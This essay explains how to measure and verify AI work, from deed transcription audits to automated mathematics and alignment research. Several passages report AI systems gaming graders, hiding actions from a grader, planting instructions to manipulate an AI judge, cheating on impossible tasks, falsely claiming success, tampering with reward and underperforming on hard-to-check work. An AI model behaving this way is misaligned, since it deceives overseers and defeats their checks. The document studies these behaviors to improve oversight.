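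These tests can use real documents, including stained ones, and need no expert. Suppose the county changes the buyer's name on 500 deeds, and the AI then records a different price for 15 of them. As with repeated questions, at least one of the two prices recorded for each of those 15 deeds must be wrong, so at least 15 of the 1,000 recorded prices, or 1.5%, are wrong.

The test misses consistent errors, as repeating a question does. For example, old documents sometimes abbreviate September as "7ber", from the Latin for seven. An AI that reads this as July will record the wrong month whether or not someone changes the buyer's name or the day of the month, so neither change exposes the mistake. Replacing "7ber" with "September" would expose it, because the recorded month would change when it should stay the same. But only someone who already knew the abbreviation would think of that test.

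### Can an AI help people check?

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could get good answers from an assistant they had reason to distrust. They chose two sets of multiple-choice questions that experts could answer but that neither ordinary people nor the assistant could answer reliably. One set came from specialized exams. The other covered 5,000-word stories, and people had only five minutes, too little time to read a whole story. They could question the assistant in any way they liked.

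| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the assistant | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants working with the assistant did better than either did alone, partly because they found ways to cross-examine it. Some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up.

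The experiment was small, with four people per task after the researchers excluded one from each group who did very well without help. It was also easier than checking newly feasible work, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn when to trust the assistant.

Access to the assistant also raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The combined vote had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The researchers concluded that the method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use.

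Later researchers tried more structured methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. The assistants have also become much better since 2022, so people have less to add. In the audits described earlier, GPT-5.5 alone correctly answered about 81% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam set.

In a more recent experiment by Dong and colleagues, seeing an AI's comments reduced participants' average error from 0.87 points to 0.73 on the five-point scale for scores that the researchers hadn't tampered with. But the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, which probably favored participants who moved towards the AI.

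### When each expert can only rule answers out

Some work is beyond any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how specialists can still measure an AI's accuracy on such work, even if each can say only whether an item belongs to their own field.

Suppose an AI has sorted thousands of old hospital records into five groups by cause of death, such as heart disease and infection. A cardiologist can tell whether heart disease caused a death but can't reliably choose among the other four causes. For each record in a random sample, the hospital picks one of five specialists at random and asks only whether the cause of death is in that specialist's field.

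A "no" rules out one wrong group. If the AI put the record in a wrong group, there is a one-in-four chance that this is the group the specialist ruled out, because there are four wrong groups and the hospital chose the specialist at random. The AI's true error rate is therefore four times the rate at which its answer matches a ruled-out group. If that happens on 20 of 400 records, or 5%, the error rate is about 20% and the accuracy about 80%. With K groups, and with q as the share of records on which the AI avoided the ruled-out group, the accuracy is:

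A = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − q)

Ruling out one diagnosis gives much less information than knowing the right one. To match the precision of one full diagnosis, the hospital needs 1 + (K − 2)/A rule-outs, or 4.75 in this example. The 400 rule-outs therefore give about as much precision as 84 full diagnoses, and the 95% interval for accuracy is roughly 71% to 89%.

Some specialists will say yes, though, which settles the diagnosis for that record. The hospital would have to ask about 500 questions to get 400 noes, and the other 100 answers would be yeses. Combining both kinds of answer gives the same precision as about 184 full diagnoses.

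The hospital could instead pass each record from one specialist to another until someone said yes or only one group remained. That would take 2.8 questions per record on average, so 500 questions would settle about 179 records, with almost the same precision. So the main advantage of Yin and colleagues' method is that each record needs only one specialist, which matters when specialists are hard to schedule or records are hard to pass around.

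The method works much less well when there are many options and the AI is often wrong. Yin and colleagues tried it on Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the AI was right only about a fifth of the time. By their formula, one full answer in this case is worth about 70 rule-outs. Using rule-outs alone on the smaller version of this test, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 11%, with a typical error of 16 percentage points. The method worked much better on medical abstracts, where the estimate was 69% from rule-outs alone and 70% from full answers.

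No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the rule-outs from known answers, so all of them were correct. Real specialists will make mistakes, and the estimate is sensitive to them. If each specialist wrongly rejects one in ten records that belong to their field, the hospital will estimate an accuracy of about 73% when the true figure is 80%. The hospital could measure this error rate by including some records where an autopsy had already established the cause of death and counting how often the right specialist rejected them.

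## What happens when the checks are also used to train or adjust the AI?

When a county clerk finds mistakes in the AI's entries, the county will want to use the deeds the clerk checked to fix the cause. Once staff have adjusted the AI to do well on those deeds, its results on them no longer give an unbiased error rate for the archive.

Suppose the clerk checks 400 random deeds and finds 20 wrong entries. In 12 of them, the AI recorded the mortgage that the buyer took over instead of the sale price. The other 8 have unrelated causes, such as a smudged digit or a price written in the margin. Staff add a rule about mortgages to the AI's instructions, rerun the AI on the same 400 deeds, and then add a separate rule for each of the 8 that are still wrong.

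| Instructions | Wrong in the checked sample | Wrong in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 400 (5%) | 5% |
| With the mortgage rule | 8 of 400 (2%) | 2% |
| With eight more rules | 0 of 400 | 2% |

The mortgage rule works throughout the archive. The other eight rules fix only eight deeds, and about 20,000 more deeds have oddities that no rule covers. By the rule of three, a random sample of 400 with no errors would put the error rate below 0.75%, but the actual rate is 2%.

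This can happen even if staff never look at the individual mistakes. If they try ten sets of instructions, each with a true error rate of 5%, and keep whichever does best on the same 200 deeds, the winner will make only 5 or 6 mistakes on average. Its error rate will seem to be about 2.8%. (This assumes that the ten versions make their mistakes independently. Real versions would share many of them, so the gap would be smaller.)

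### Keeping a clean measurement

The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh random sample after the last change. The old sample can still help find faults and check that a new rule hasn't broken something that used to work.

At 33 hours per sample, this takes a lot of staff time if the instructions keep changing. The county could instead have someone record the correct dates and prices for a random set of deeds in advance and keep those answers from the staff who adjust the AI. A computer can then score every new version on this sealed holdout. This works for deeds because the right price doesn't depend on what the AI wrote. It works much less well for summaries of statutes, because a person would have to judge each new summary.

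Anthropic does something similar for code in one evaluation in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The model sees some of the tests that its program must pass, and Anthropic then runs hidden tests that cover slightly different cases. A program that fails the hidden tests probably fits the visible ones too narrowly. This happened on 3% of the problems for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and on none for Opus 4.6.

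A holdout becomes less reliable each time staff consult it, because they may keep changes that happen to suit those particular deeds. The county can limit this by letting them submit at most ten versions, telling them only whether each one passed, and stopping at the first pass. The pass mark then has to allow for ten chances to pass by luck. If only one version is submitted and it makes 6 mistakes in 400, the county can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 2.9%. To keep the same overall risk across ten tries, the county must use a 99.5% limit for each, which is 3.9% for the same 6 mistakes. The higher limit seems acceptable, since ten fresh samples would take 330 hours.

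The calculation works only if staff learn nothing except "pass" or "fail". After three failures they will submit a fourth version, but they can't tailor it to the earlier scores. If they see exact scores, they can keep whatever raised the score and drop whatever lowered it, and an allowance for ten versions is no longer enough. If they see which deeds were wrong, the situation is the same as in the first example.

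### Training on approval

AI companies adjust their models on a far larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more of the kinds of answers they rate highly. This removes errors that the raters notice but not those they miss, and it can turn noticeable errors into ones that raters miss.

For example, an AI might be unable to read the price on 3% of the deeds. At first it leaves those entries blank, and the clerk marks them all as wrong. After training on the clerk's approval, it fills in plausible prices instead, and the clerk catches only a third of them. The detected error rate falls from 3% to 1%, but the actual rate stays at 3%. The county is worse off because readers could at least see which prices were missing when the entries were blank.

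Training can lower the rate of detected errors because the AI makes fewer errors or because the checker catches a smaller share of them. The catch rate that the county measured with planted errors before training is therefore out of date, and the clerk needs a new test, with planted errors like the ones the AI makes now.

Even training a model to give correct answers can make its work harder to check. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an experiment from Leike's time at OpenAI in which people had 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution to a grade-school math problem was right. When the team trained the model only to get the answer right, people became worse at judging its solutions. The team then had one model try to solve the problem correctly and another try to solve it incorrectly, while both tried to convince a small model that their solution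 was right. Over successive rounds of this training, people judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly, but the model solved far fewer problems than it probably could have.

There is also evidence that models sometimes take account of how they will be graded. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a small number of episodes where the model's internal activity suggested that it was reasoning about its grader. In one, it was working out how to hide certain actions from the grader, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning. An early version also knowingly submitted wrong proofs to difficult math problems, and its competence made this behavior harder to spot, though still detectable. In fewer than ten cases, an earlier version planted instructions to manipulate an AI judge that kept rejecting its code. Monitoring didn't find this behavior in the final model.

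Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported, but that it also tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. Anthropic thinks this reasoning had only modest effects on the model's behavior. The reasoning still makes the improvement somewhat harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test may report flaws more carefully there than in ordinary work.

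In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model launched unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. But it appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or no rewarded way to misbehave, so an auditor who ran only those tests would have approved it.

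### How often models cheat on impossible tasks

Two figures from 2026 system cards suggest that cheating is common. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on a different impossible task in 29% of samples. The figures measure different things, and neither is a rate for ordinary work.

Anthropic's test gives a model programming problems designed to be unsolvable, along with tools for working on them. The model can keep trying until it gives up or cheats, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. An automatic classifier counts the cheating. The 45% figure is from the April 2026 system card for Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that this figure applies when nothing in the prompt discourages cheating. When the prompt did discourage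 it, the rate was 12.5%, according to the card's table as reproduced in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026).

Every rate in that table is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attempts per model. If so, the 95% interval is about 29% to 62% for the 45% rate and about 4% to 27% for the 12.5% rate. The prompt clearly helped, but the gap between Opus 4.7 at 45% and Mythos Preview at 37.5% is too small to show that Opus 4.7 cheats more by default. The results also seem to depend on the setup. With a prompt against cheating, Opus 4.6 cheated on 23% of the tasks in its own card and 37.5% in the later table, after Anthropic had given the models tools like those in its coding product. Some of that difference could be chance.

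The 29% is from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, gave a near-final version an impossible programming task and counted how often the model lied about completing it. The rates for the earlier models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 7% and 10%. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of whether a model conceals or misrepresents important information, so the problem may be specific to tasks that the model can't do.

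Newly feasible work includes tasks the AI can't complete, because some of the deeds in any large archive will be illegible. A county could black out the price on 50 deeds and count how often the AI reports one anyway. This test takes little effort, and nobody has to know the real price, because the AI should always report that it can't read it.

### Relying on training to carry over

If approval is a poor guide on hard tasks, developers can instead train the AI on tasks that people can check and rely on what it learns to carry over to the rest. The county could train its AI on typed deeds, where the clerk rarely makes mistakes, and then use it on faded handwritten ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

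Weak-to-strong generalization is a related idea, in which the supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in 2023, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. As Leike explains the experiment, they trained the small model on half of the data with correct labels, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the larger model with one trained on correct labels. A common measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

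gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger model reaches 74% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% (the ceiling) when trained on correct ones, the larger model has recovered 70% of the gap. It can do better than the small model because it already knows a lot about the task and may not copy every mistake.

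On ordinary language tasks, the larger models clearly outperformed their supervisors, even when the larger models' initial training had used up to 10,000 times as much computing power. They hardly did so when predicting which of two answers people would prefer, the task that matters most for training on approval. Leike takes this result as some evidence that human feedback will stop working well once models are more capable than their raters, but he warns that this is an argument by analogy, since people are not small models. More recently, AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in a task from alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as intended, but they also found ways to game the scoring, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026).

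Evidence from 2026 gives less reason to expect that honest behavior on easy tasks will carry over to hard ones. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 difficult coding problems similar to those it had trained on, chosen because earlier models often cheated on them, and found no cheating. On the impossible tasks, which were unlike its training, Opus 4.6 cheated half the time by default. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since only the first set can be solved honestly. But someone who had seen only the first result would have had little reason to expect the second.

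Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern outside coding. It reports that models barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. This is one user's impression and may have several causes, but we would expect it if models' effort on checkable tasks carried over poorly to tasks that are hard to check.

### Testing on tasks that nobody can judge

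Burns and colleagues could measure how well their larger models did because they had correct labels, which they kept out of the training. No such labels exist for a task that nobody can check, so researchers can't directly measure whether training carries over to it.

To study this problem, Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, looks for tasks with three properties: they come from the real world, people can't judge them reliably without help, and they have a known answer to score against. The last two seem to conflict, because if a task has a known answer, somebody could usually judge it. He recommends taking a real piece of work and deliberately adding a subtle flaw, a method he credits to another researcher. Nobody needs to know how good the original was, because the altered version is almost certainly worse. The experimenter then shows each person only one of the two versions, chosen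 at random, and tests whether they can find the flaw, with or without an AI's help. The known answer is the flaw's location, which the participants aren't told.

This is the planted-error test again, used to compare methods of supervision, and it has the same weakness. Leike's team at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs people had inserted into code, and it became much better at finding bugs of that kind. The team then tried it on other models' programs, some of which contained real mistakes. People who used it judged these programs slightly more accurately on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

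The county could test its own AI similarly by training it on typed deeds and scoring it on handwritten ones whose prices also appear in old tax records. A good score would be evidence that the AI can accurately read other handwritten deeds of similar quality, but much weaker evidence that it can read deeds too damaged for anyone to read, especially if the tax office kept better records for properties whose deeds survived in good condition.

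## How are the results of automated science checked?

AI systems now prove theorems, analyze data and test training methods in bulk. The work needed to check a result depends mostly on the kind of result. Some results that nobody could find for decades take minutes to confirm, while others take as long to check as they would have taken to produce by hand.

### Answers that confirm themselves

A widely used US standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, relies on a set of elliptic curves. Each curve is defined partly by an arbitrary number called a seed, and the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where it got them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that Claude found the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. It says the best earlier story was that an NSA employee had scrambled a joke sentence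 along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that he wrote his own version of the procedure and got the published seeds from timestamps in 1997 and 1998. Anyone can start the generator at the listed time and see whether the seed comes out, without trusting Claude or knowing how it found the answer. Coincidence isn't a serious possibility, because the generator has 48 bits of internal state and can produce at most 2^48 of the 2^160 possible seeds. An unrelated seed would be among them about once in 5 × 10^33 tries, and Valsorda lists ten that match.

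An answer like this settles only the question it addresses. Valsorda's list also contains 11 unpublished seeds that passed every known test, and he found no good explanation for why the NSA skipped them. Because people had long suspected the NSA of picking seeds to suit itself, he counted the choices it could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so if the NSA could use any second and any of the first 16 candidates, it had about 2^30 options. A technique that two cryptographers described in 2017 for hiding a weakness would have exploited 2^70 options.

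Little newly feasible work produces results that can be verified from the output alone. When an AI reports the date on a deed, or reports that a statute doesn't include a particular crime, the report doesn't contain proof that it is correct.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a formal language with a built-in checker. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts Lean therefore only has to read the theorem, to check that its formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, which Lean can't do.

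For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalize it as "for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with q − p at most 2." This omits the requirement that q be the larger prime, which is easy to miss. If p is 101 and q is 53, then q − p is −48, which is at most 2. Any two different primes above N satisfy the condition as long as the larger is called p, so the statement follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a proof a few lines long, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open.

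Mathematicians can test a formal statement by changing it, much as a county can test an AI by editing a deed. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Changing the 2 to a 1 should make the formal statement false, since 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. If the faulty version is changed this way, it can still be proved, which exposes the mistake. Another test is to have two people formalize the conjecture separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one of them had made this mistake, proving equivalence would require proving the twin prime conjecture itself.

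OpenAI's largest batch of results, released on October 6, came from posing about 4,000 open problems to a model and publishing what it solved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the 372 results four days later in *On mass-produced math*. Of these, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. About 42%, or 156, came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

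The other 216 or so had to be checked by people reading them. By then there had been 3 withdrawals and 14 repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Those 17 make up 4.6% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because readers had had four days and presumably started with the problems that interested them.

Auditing the formal statements would take comparatively little work. If specialists compared a random sample of 60 of the 156 statements with the original problems and found no mismatch, they could conclude by the rule of three that fewer than about 8 of the 156 are wrong. They would not have to read the proofs, but they would have to read the definitions that each statement relies on, which can be much longer than the statement itself.

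A Lean proof may also cover only part of what a paper says. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They describe spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers also conclude that there are infinitely many. A reader who knows only that the work "is in Lean" could easily assume that Lean had checked this further conclusion too.

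Even when everyone accepts a proof, people still have to understand it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the October 26 manuscripts, including the one on local smoothing, as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository that OpenAI set up for the earlier batch, with a protocol for revising papers so readers can see what changed after publication.

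### Claims about the world

To check an empirical claim, such as one about a mineral or a mouse, someone has to re-examine the data and often collect more, because a proof checker cannot confirm it.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, is an early example of how automated checking can go wrong. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new.

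Researchers who knew the chemistry found the automated analysis of the patterns unreliable. They also noticed that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, although in real materials different elements often share positions at random. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds of this kind. Rerunning the same software on the same patterns would have confirmed the discoveries, because the mistake was in the assumptions behind the software and the predictions, and finding it required knowledge of the chemistry.

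Kosmos, a more recent system made by the company Edison Scientific, has a reported error rate. It takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analyzing the data and reading the literature. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in the system's reports cites either a paper or an analysis.

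The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to test them. The scientists didn't see the code or papers behind a statement. They had to reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 73% to 94% |
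| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 63% to 94% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 34% to 80% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 70% to 87% |

Synthesis statements interpret the results, so readers are most likely to remember and use them, but about four in ten were wrong. The sample included only 19, so the true error rate could be much higher or lower. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because statements from the same report can be wrong for the same reason. The company chose the three reports as representative rather than at random, so the figures may not apply to Kosmos's reports in general.

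One step in the grading probably raised Kosmos's score a little. When scientists initially answered "unsure" because a statement was malformed or lacked information, the researchers clarified it and asked again. That is reasonable for testing whether the idea behind a statement was right, but someone reading an ordinary Kosmos report has only the original wording.

On average, each discovery in these reports rests on 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and the chance that all 25 are right would be well under 1% if the errors were independent. Finding the wrong claims takes a lot of work. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a person needs two hours for one of Kosmos's data analyses, and each discovery draws on eight or nine agent runs. If those runs were all data analyses, a person would need 16 to 18 hours to redo them for one discovery, and a report contains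 three or four discoveries.

Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. They asked collaborating scientists how long it would have taken them to produce the findings of a full run, and the average answer was about six months. This estimate of effort saved doesn't subtract the time spent checking which findings are true.

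### Repeating an analysis and replicating a finding

Kosmos's best result on a known answer also shows why synthesis is the weak point. The researchers gave it brain chemistry data from mice whose cooled brains had suffered less injury, but not the original team's unpublished conclusions. Its estimates of how much the top 15 chemicals had changed nearly matched the original ones (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match). It also reached the same main conclusion, that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

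Kosmos also concluded that the brains were not making these building blocks from scratch. The data couldn't settle that, since they covered only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast it was being made. A checker who compared only the numbers would have given the analysis nearly full marks and missed the unsupported conclusion.

For another discovery, about proteins that decline as Alzheimer's disease damages neurons, the team had its data analysis agent test Kosmos's claim five times on the same dataset, and all five runs supported it. This is good evidence that the result wasn't caused by a one-off coding error, but weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the same agent used the same data each time and the prompt stated the claim to be tested. A flaw in the dataset would probably have affected all five runs.

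The team made a stronger check by using other data. One of Kosmos's most original findings was that certain neurons in aging mice lose a set of proteins that keep their outer membrane in order. This loss might mark the neurons for removal by immune cells. The researchers found the same pattern in another group's mouse data, though the changes were more modest, and a comparable trend in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. An experiment would still be needed to prove that losing the proteins causes the neurons to be removed.

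A statement about the literature can cite a real paper that doesn't support it. Lavinda has students check whether each cited paper exists and then whether it supports the exact claim. The scientists who checked Kosmos's literature statements instead looked for any support they could find, so a statement could pass even if Kosmos had cited the wrong paper for it.

### Agents that work towards a score

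If a number measures success on a research problem, nobody needs to judge the ideas. The AI agents mentioned in an earlier section recovered 97% of the performance gap when a weak model supervised a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran that experiment at Anthropic with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents proposed methods, trained models, shared their findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a scoring server that held the correct answers.

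Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23, meaning they recovered 23% of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers adapted published methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit as often as they liked.

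They also gamed the score, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it didn't need the weak supervisor. On coding problems, agents worked out which model had probably written each solution and how often that model's solutions were correct.
- Training depends partly on chance, so some agents trained many copies of a model, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
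- Some agents changed a single answer, resubmitted and watched whether the score rose or fell, which revealed the correct answer. They did this for the five questions they were least sure of.
- On coding problems, agents simply ran the programs to see whether they worked.

Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, they budgeted their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score.

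It is hard to say how much of the 0.97 came from gaming, but probably not most of it. The best method also beat the human-tuned methods on math and coding datasets that the agents hadn't used to develop it. Another top method worked on the math dataset but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues tried a third, which had scored 0.78, on Anthropic's production system with a much larger model. It improved results by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they set up this test poorly, but anyone who had seen only the original scores would have expected a much larger improvement.

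Chen, Wen and Kirchner built many more checks into a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would make small models less prone to ten faults, such as deception and flattery. Before each run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper that nobody could change once the results were in. A monitor read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

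On that hidden benchmark, the top method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model. A second monitor searched the agents' records afterwards and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of the 39, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its fault, and none was the method the researchers reported.

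The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so the two may well share blind spots. Planting known cheats in the records would show how many the monitor misses.

Chen and colleagues are careful about their comparison with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck.

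Their check for side effects could miss fairly large drops in performance. A method failed only if a model got significantly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions. On the 200 instruction-following prompts, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. All ten winning methods passed, but instruction following got worse in all ten, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance. If the methods had no real effect, ten drops out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand experiments, assuming the ten tests were independent. They weren't fully independent, because they reused the same prompts and some of the same models, but the side effect is very probably real, even though none of the ten tests found a significant drop on its own.

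In a separate trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best attempt produced a model that scored 65% on Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behavior from another. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The 65% is harder to interpret than the Petri results from the main experiment, where Petri was an independent test, because the agents in this trial were trying to improve their Petri score.

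### Ten studies that share one assumption

Chen and colleagues limited their work to faults that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers the remaining research. It examines a plan to have AI agents do most of the work of showing that the next, more capable AI is safe. The paper argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

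One concern is that review works poorly on tasks where people's judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. Reviewers remove only the errors they notice. Suppose a batch of draft papers contains 50 coding mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 unjustified interpretations, of which they catch 10%. After review, 5 coding mistakes and 45 unjustified interpretations remain, so 90% of the remaining errors are of the kind reviewers usually miss. This also happens with papers written by people, but AI agents are trained on human approval, and each round of training pushes them further toward errors that reviewers miss.

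Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. In their example, an agent tests whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal) and names the test file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the name and change its behavior.

Their most distinctive point is about combining evidence from many studies. Copies of one AI model share the same weights and training data, and their research may also share methods and assumptions. Suppose a new AI is given a 50% chance of being safe, and ten studies then each find that it is safe. A sound study gives a favorable result 90% of the time if the AI is safe and 10% of the time if it isn't. But each study also rests on an assumption, such as that a certain honesty test measures honesty, and this assumption has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, the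 study gives a favorable result whether or not the AI is safe.

The table gives the probability that the AI is safe when every study is favorable.

| Favorable studies | Each study has its own assumption | All studies share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 of 3 | 99.6% | 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 99.999999% | 88% |
| 100 of 100 | practically certain | 50% |

If ten favorable studies rely on separate assumptions, the risk that the AI is unsafe is about one in 90 million. But if they share an assumption, they provide hardly more evidence than a single study, and the risk is about one in nine. A reader who mistakes such studies for independent ones will therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

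The last column eventually falls because a long run of only favorable results suggests that the test can't produce an unfavorable one. Even if the AI is safe, ten sound studies would all be favorable only 35% of the time, and a hundred almost never would. In this example, nine favorable results and one unfavorable would be far more reassuring than ten favorable results, because the unfavorable one shows that the test can detect a problem.

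This suggests checking the assumption directly by running the same studies on an AI deliberately trained to misbehave. If the results are also favorable for that AI, the assumption is wrong. This check applies the planted-error test to a whole body of research and has the same weakness, since planted misbehavior may be easier to detect than real misbehavior.

The example is artificial because a false assumption makes every study favorable and everyone knows the assumption is shared. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about shared assumptions that nobody has noticed. They also point out that having an agent select the few most important papers wouldn't solve the problem, because people would have to trust its selection.

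Their paper makes an argument but doesn't measure how correlated AI research is. The two Anthropic experiments offer some evidence. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose freely, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. In the follow-up, 98% of the methods against flattery used the same basic technique, taken from one earlier paper, and 95% of those against power-seeking used another. Wen and colleagues largely prevented this convergence by giving each agent a different starting direction, so experimental design can reduce the correlation. Different starting directions don't change the agents' training data, though.

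### Will later research catch the mistakes?

One reply is that science has always made mistakes and corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They eventually gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Reviewers didn't have to catch the error in advance, because people kept building on the idea until it failed.

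Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields. They note that it works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. But they argue that AI safety may not allow a second attempt. If an assessment wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe, the developers will deploy it and may discover the mistake only when the AI causes harm.

How far this applies depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a wrong assessment might first cause a small incident that people can learn from. Bowkis and colleagues also describe development in small steps, but with each generation of agents helping to assess the next, so an early error could carry over into later assessments. They concede that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, but worry that methods tested on these models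 may stop working on models that are better than people at research.

Chen and colleagues cite the paper and reply that they use an objective benchmark, not a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a fix works. This is true for flattery and jailbreaks, where a person can see the fault in an answer. But if the benchmark is a stand-in for something nobody can observe, such as how a model would behave if it had real power, someone still has to judge whether the stand-in is a good one. Bowkis and colleagues distrust that sort of judgment.

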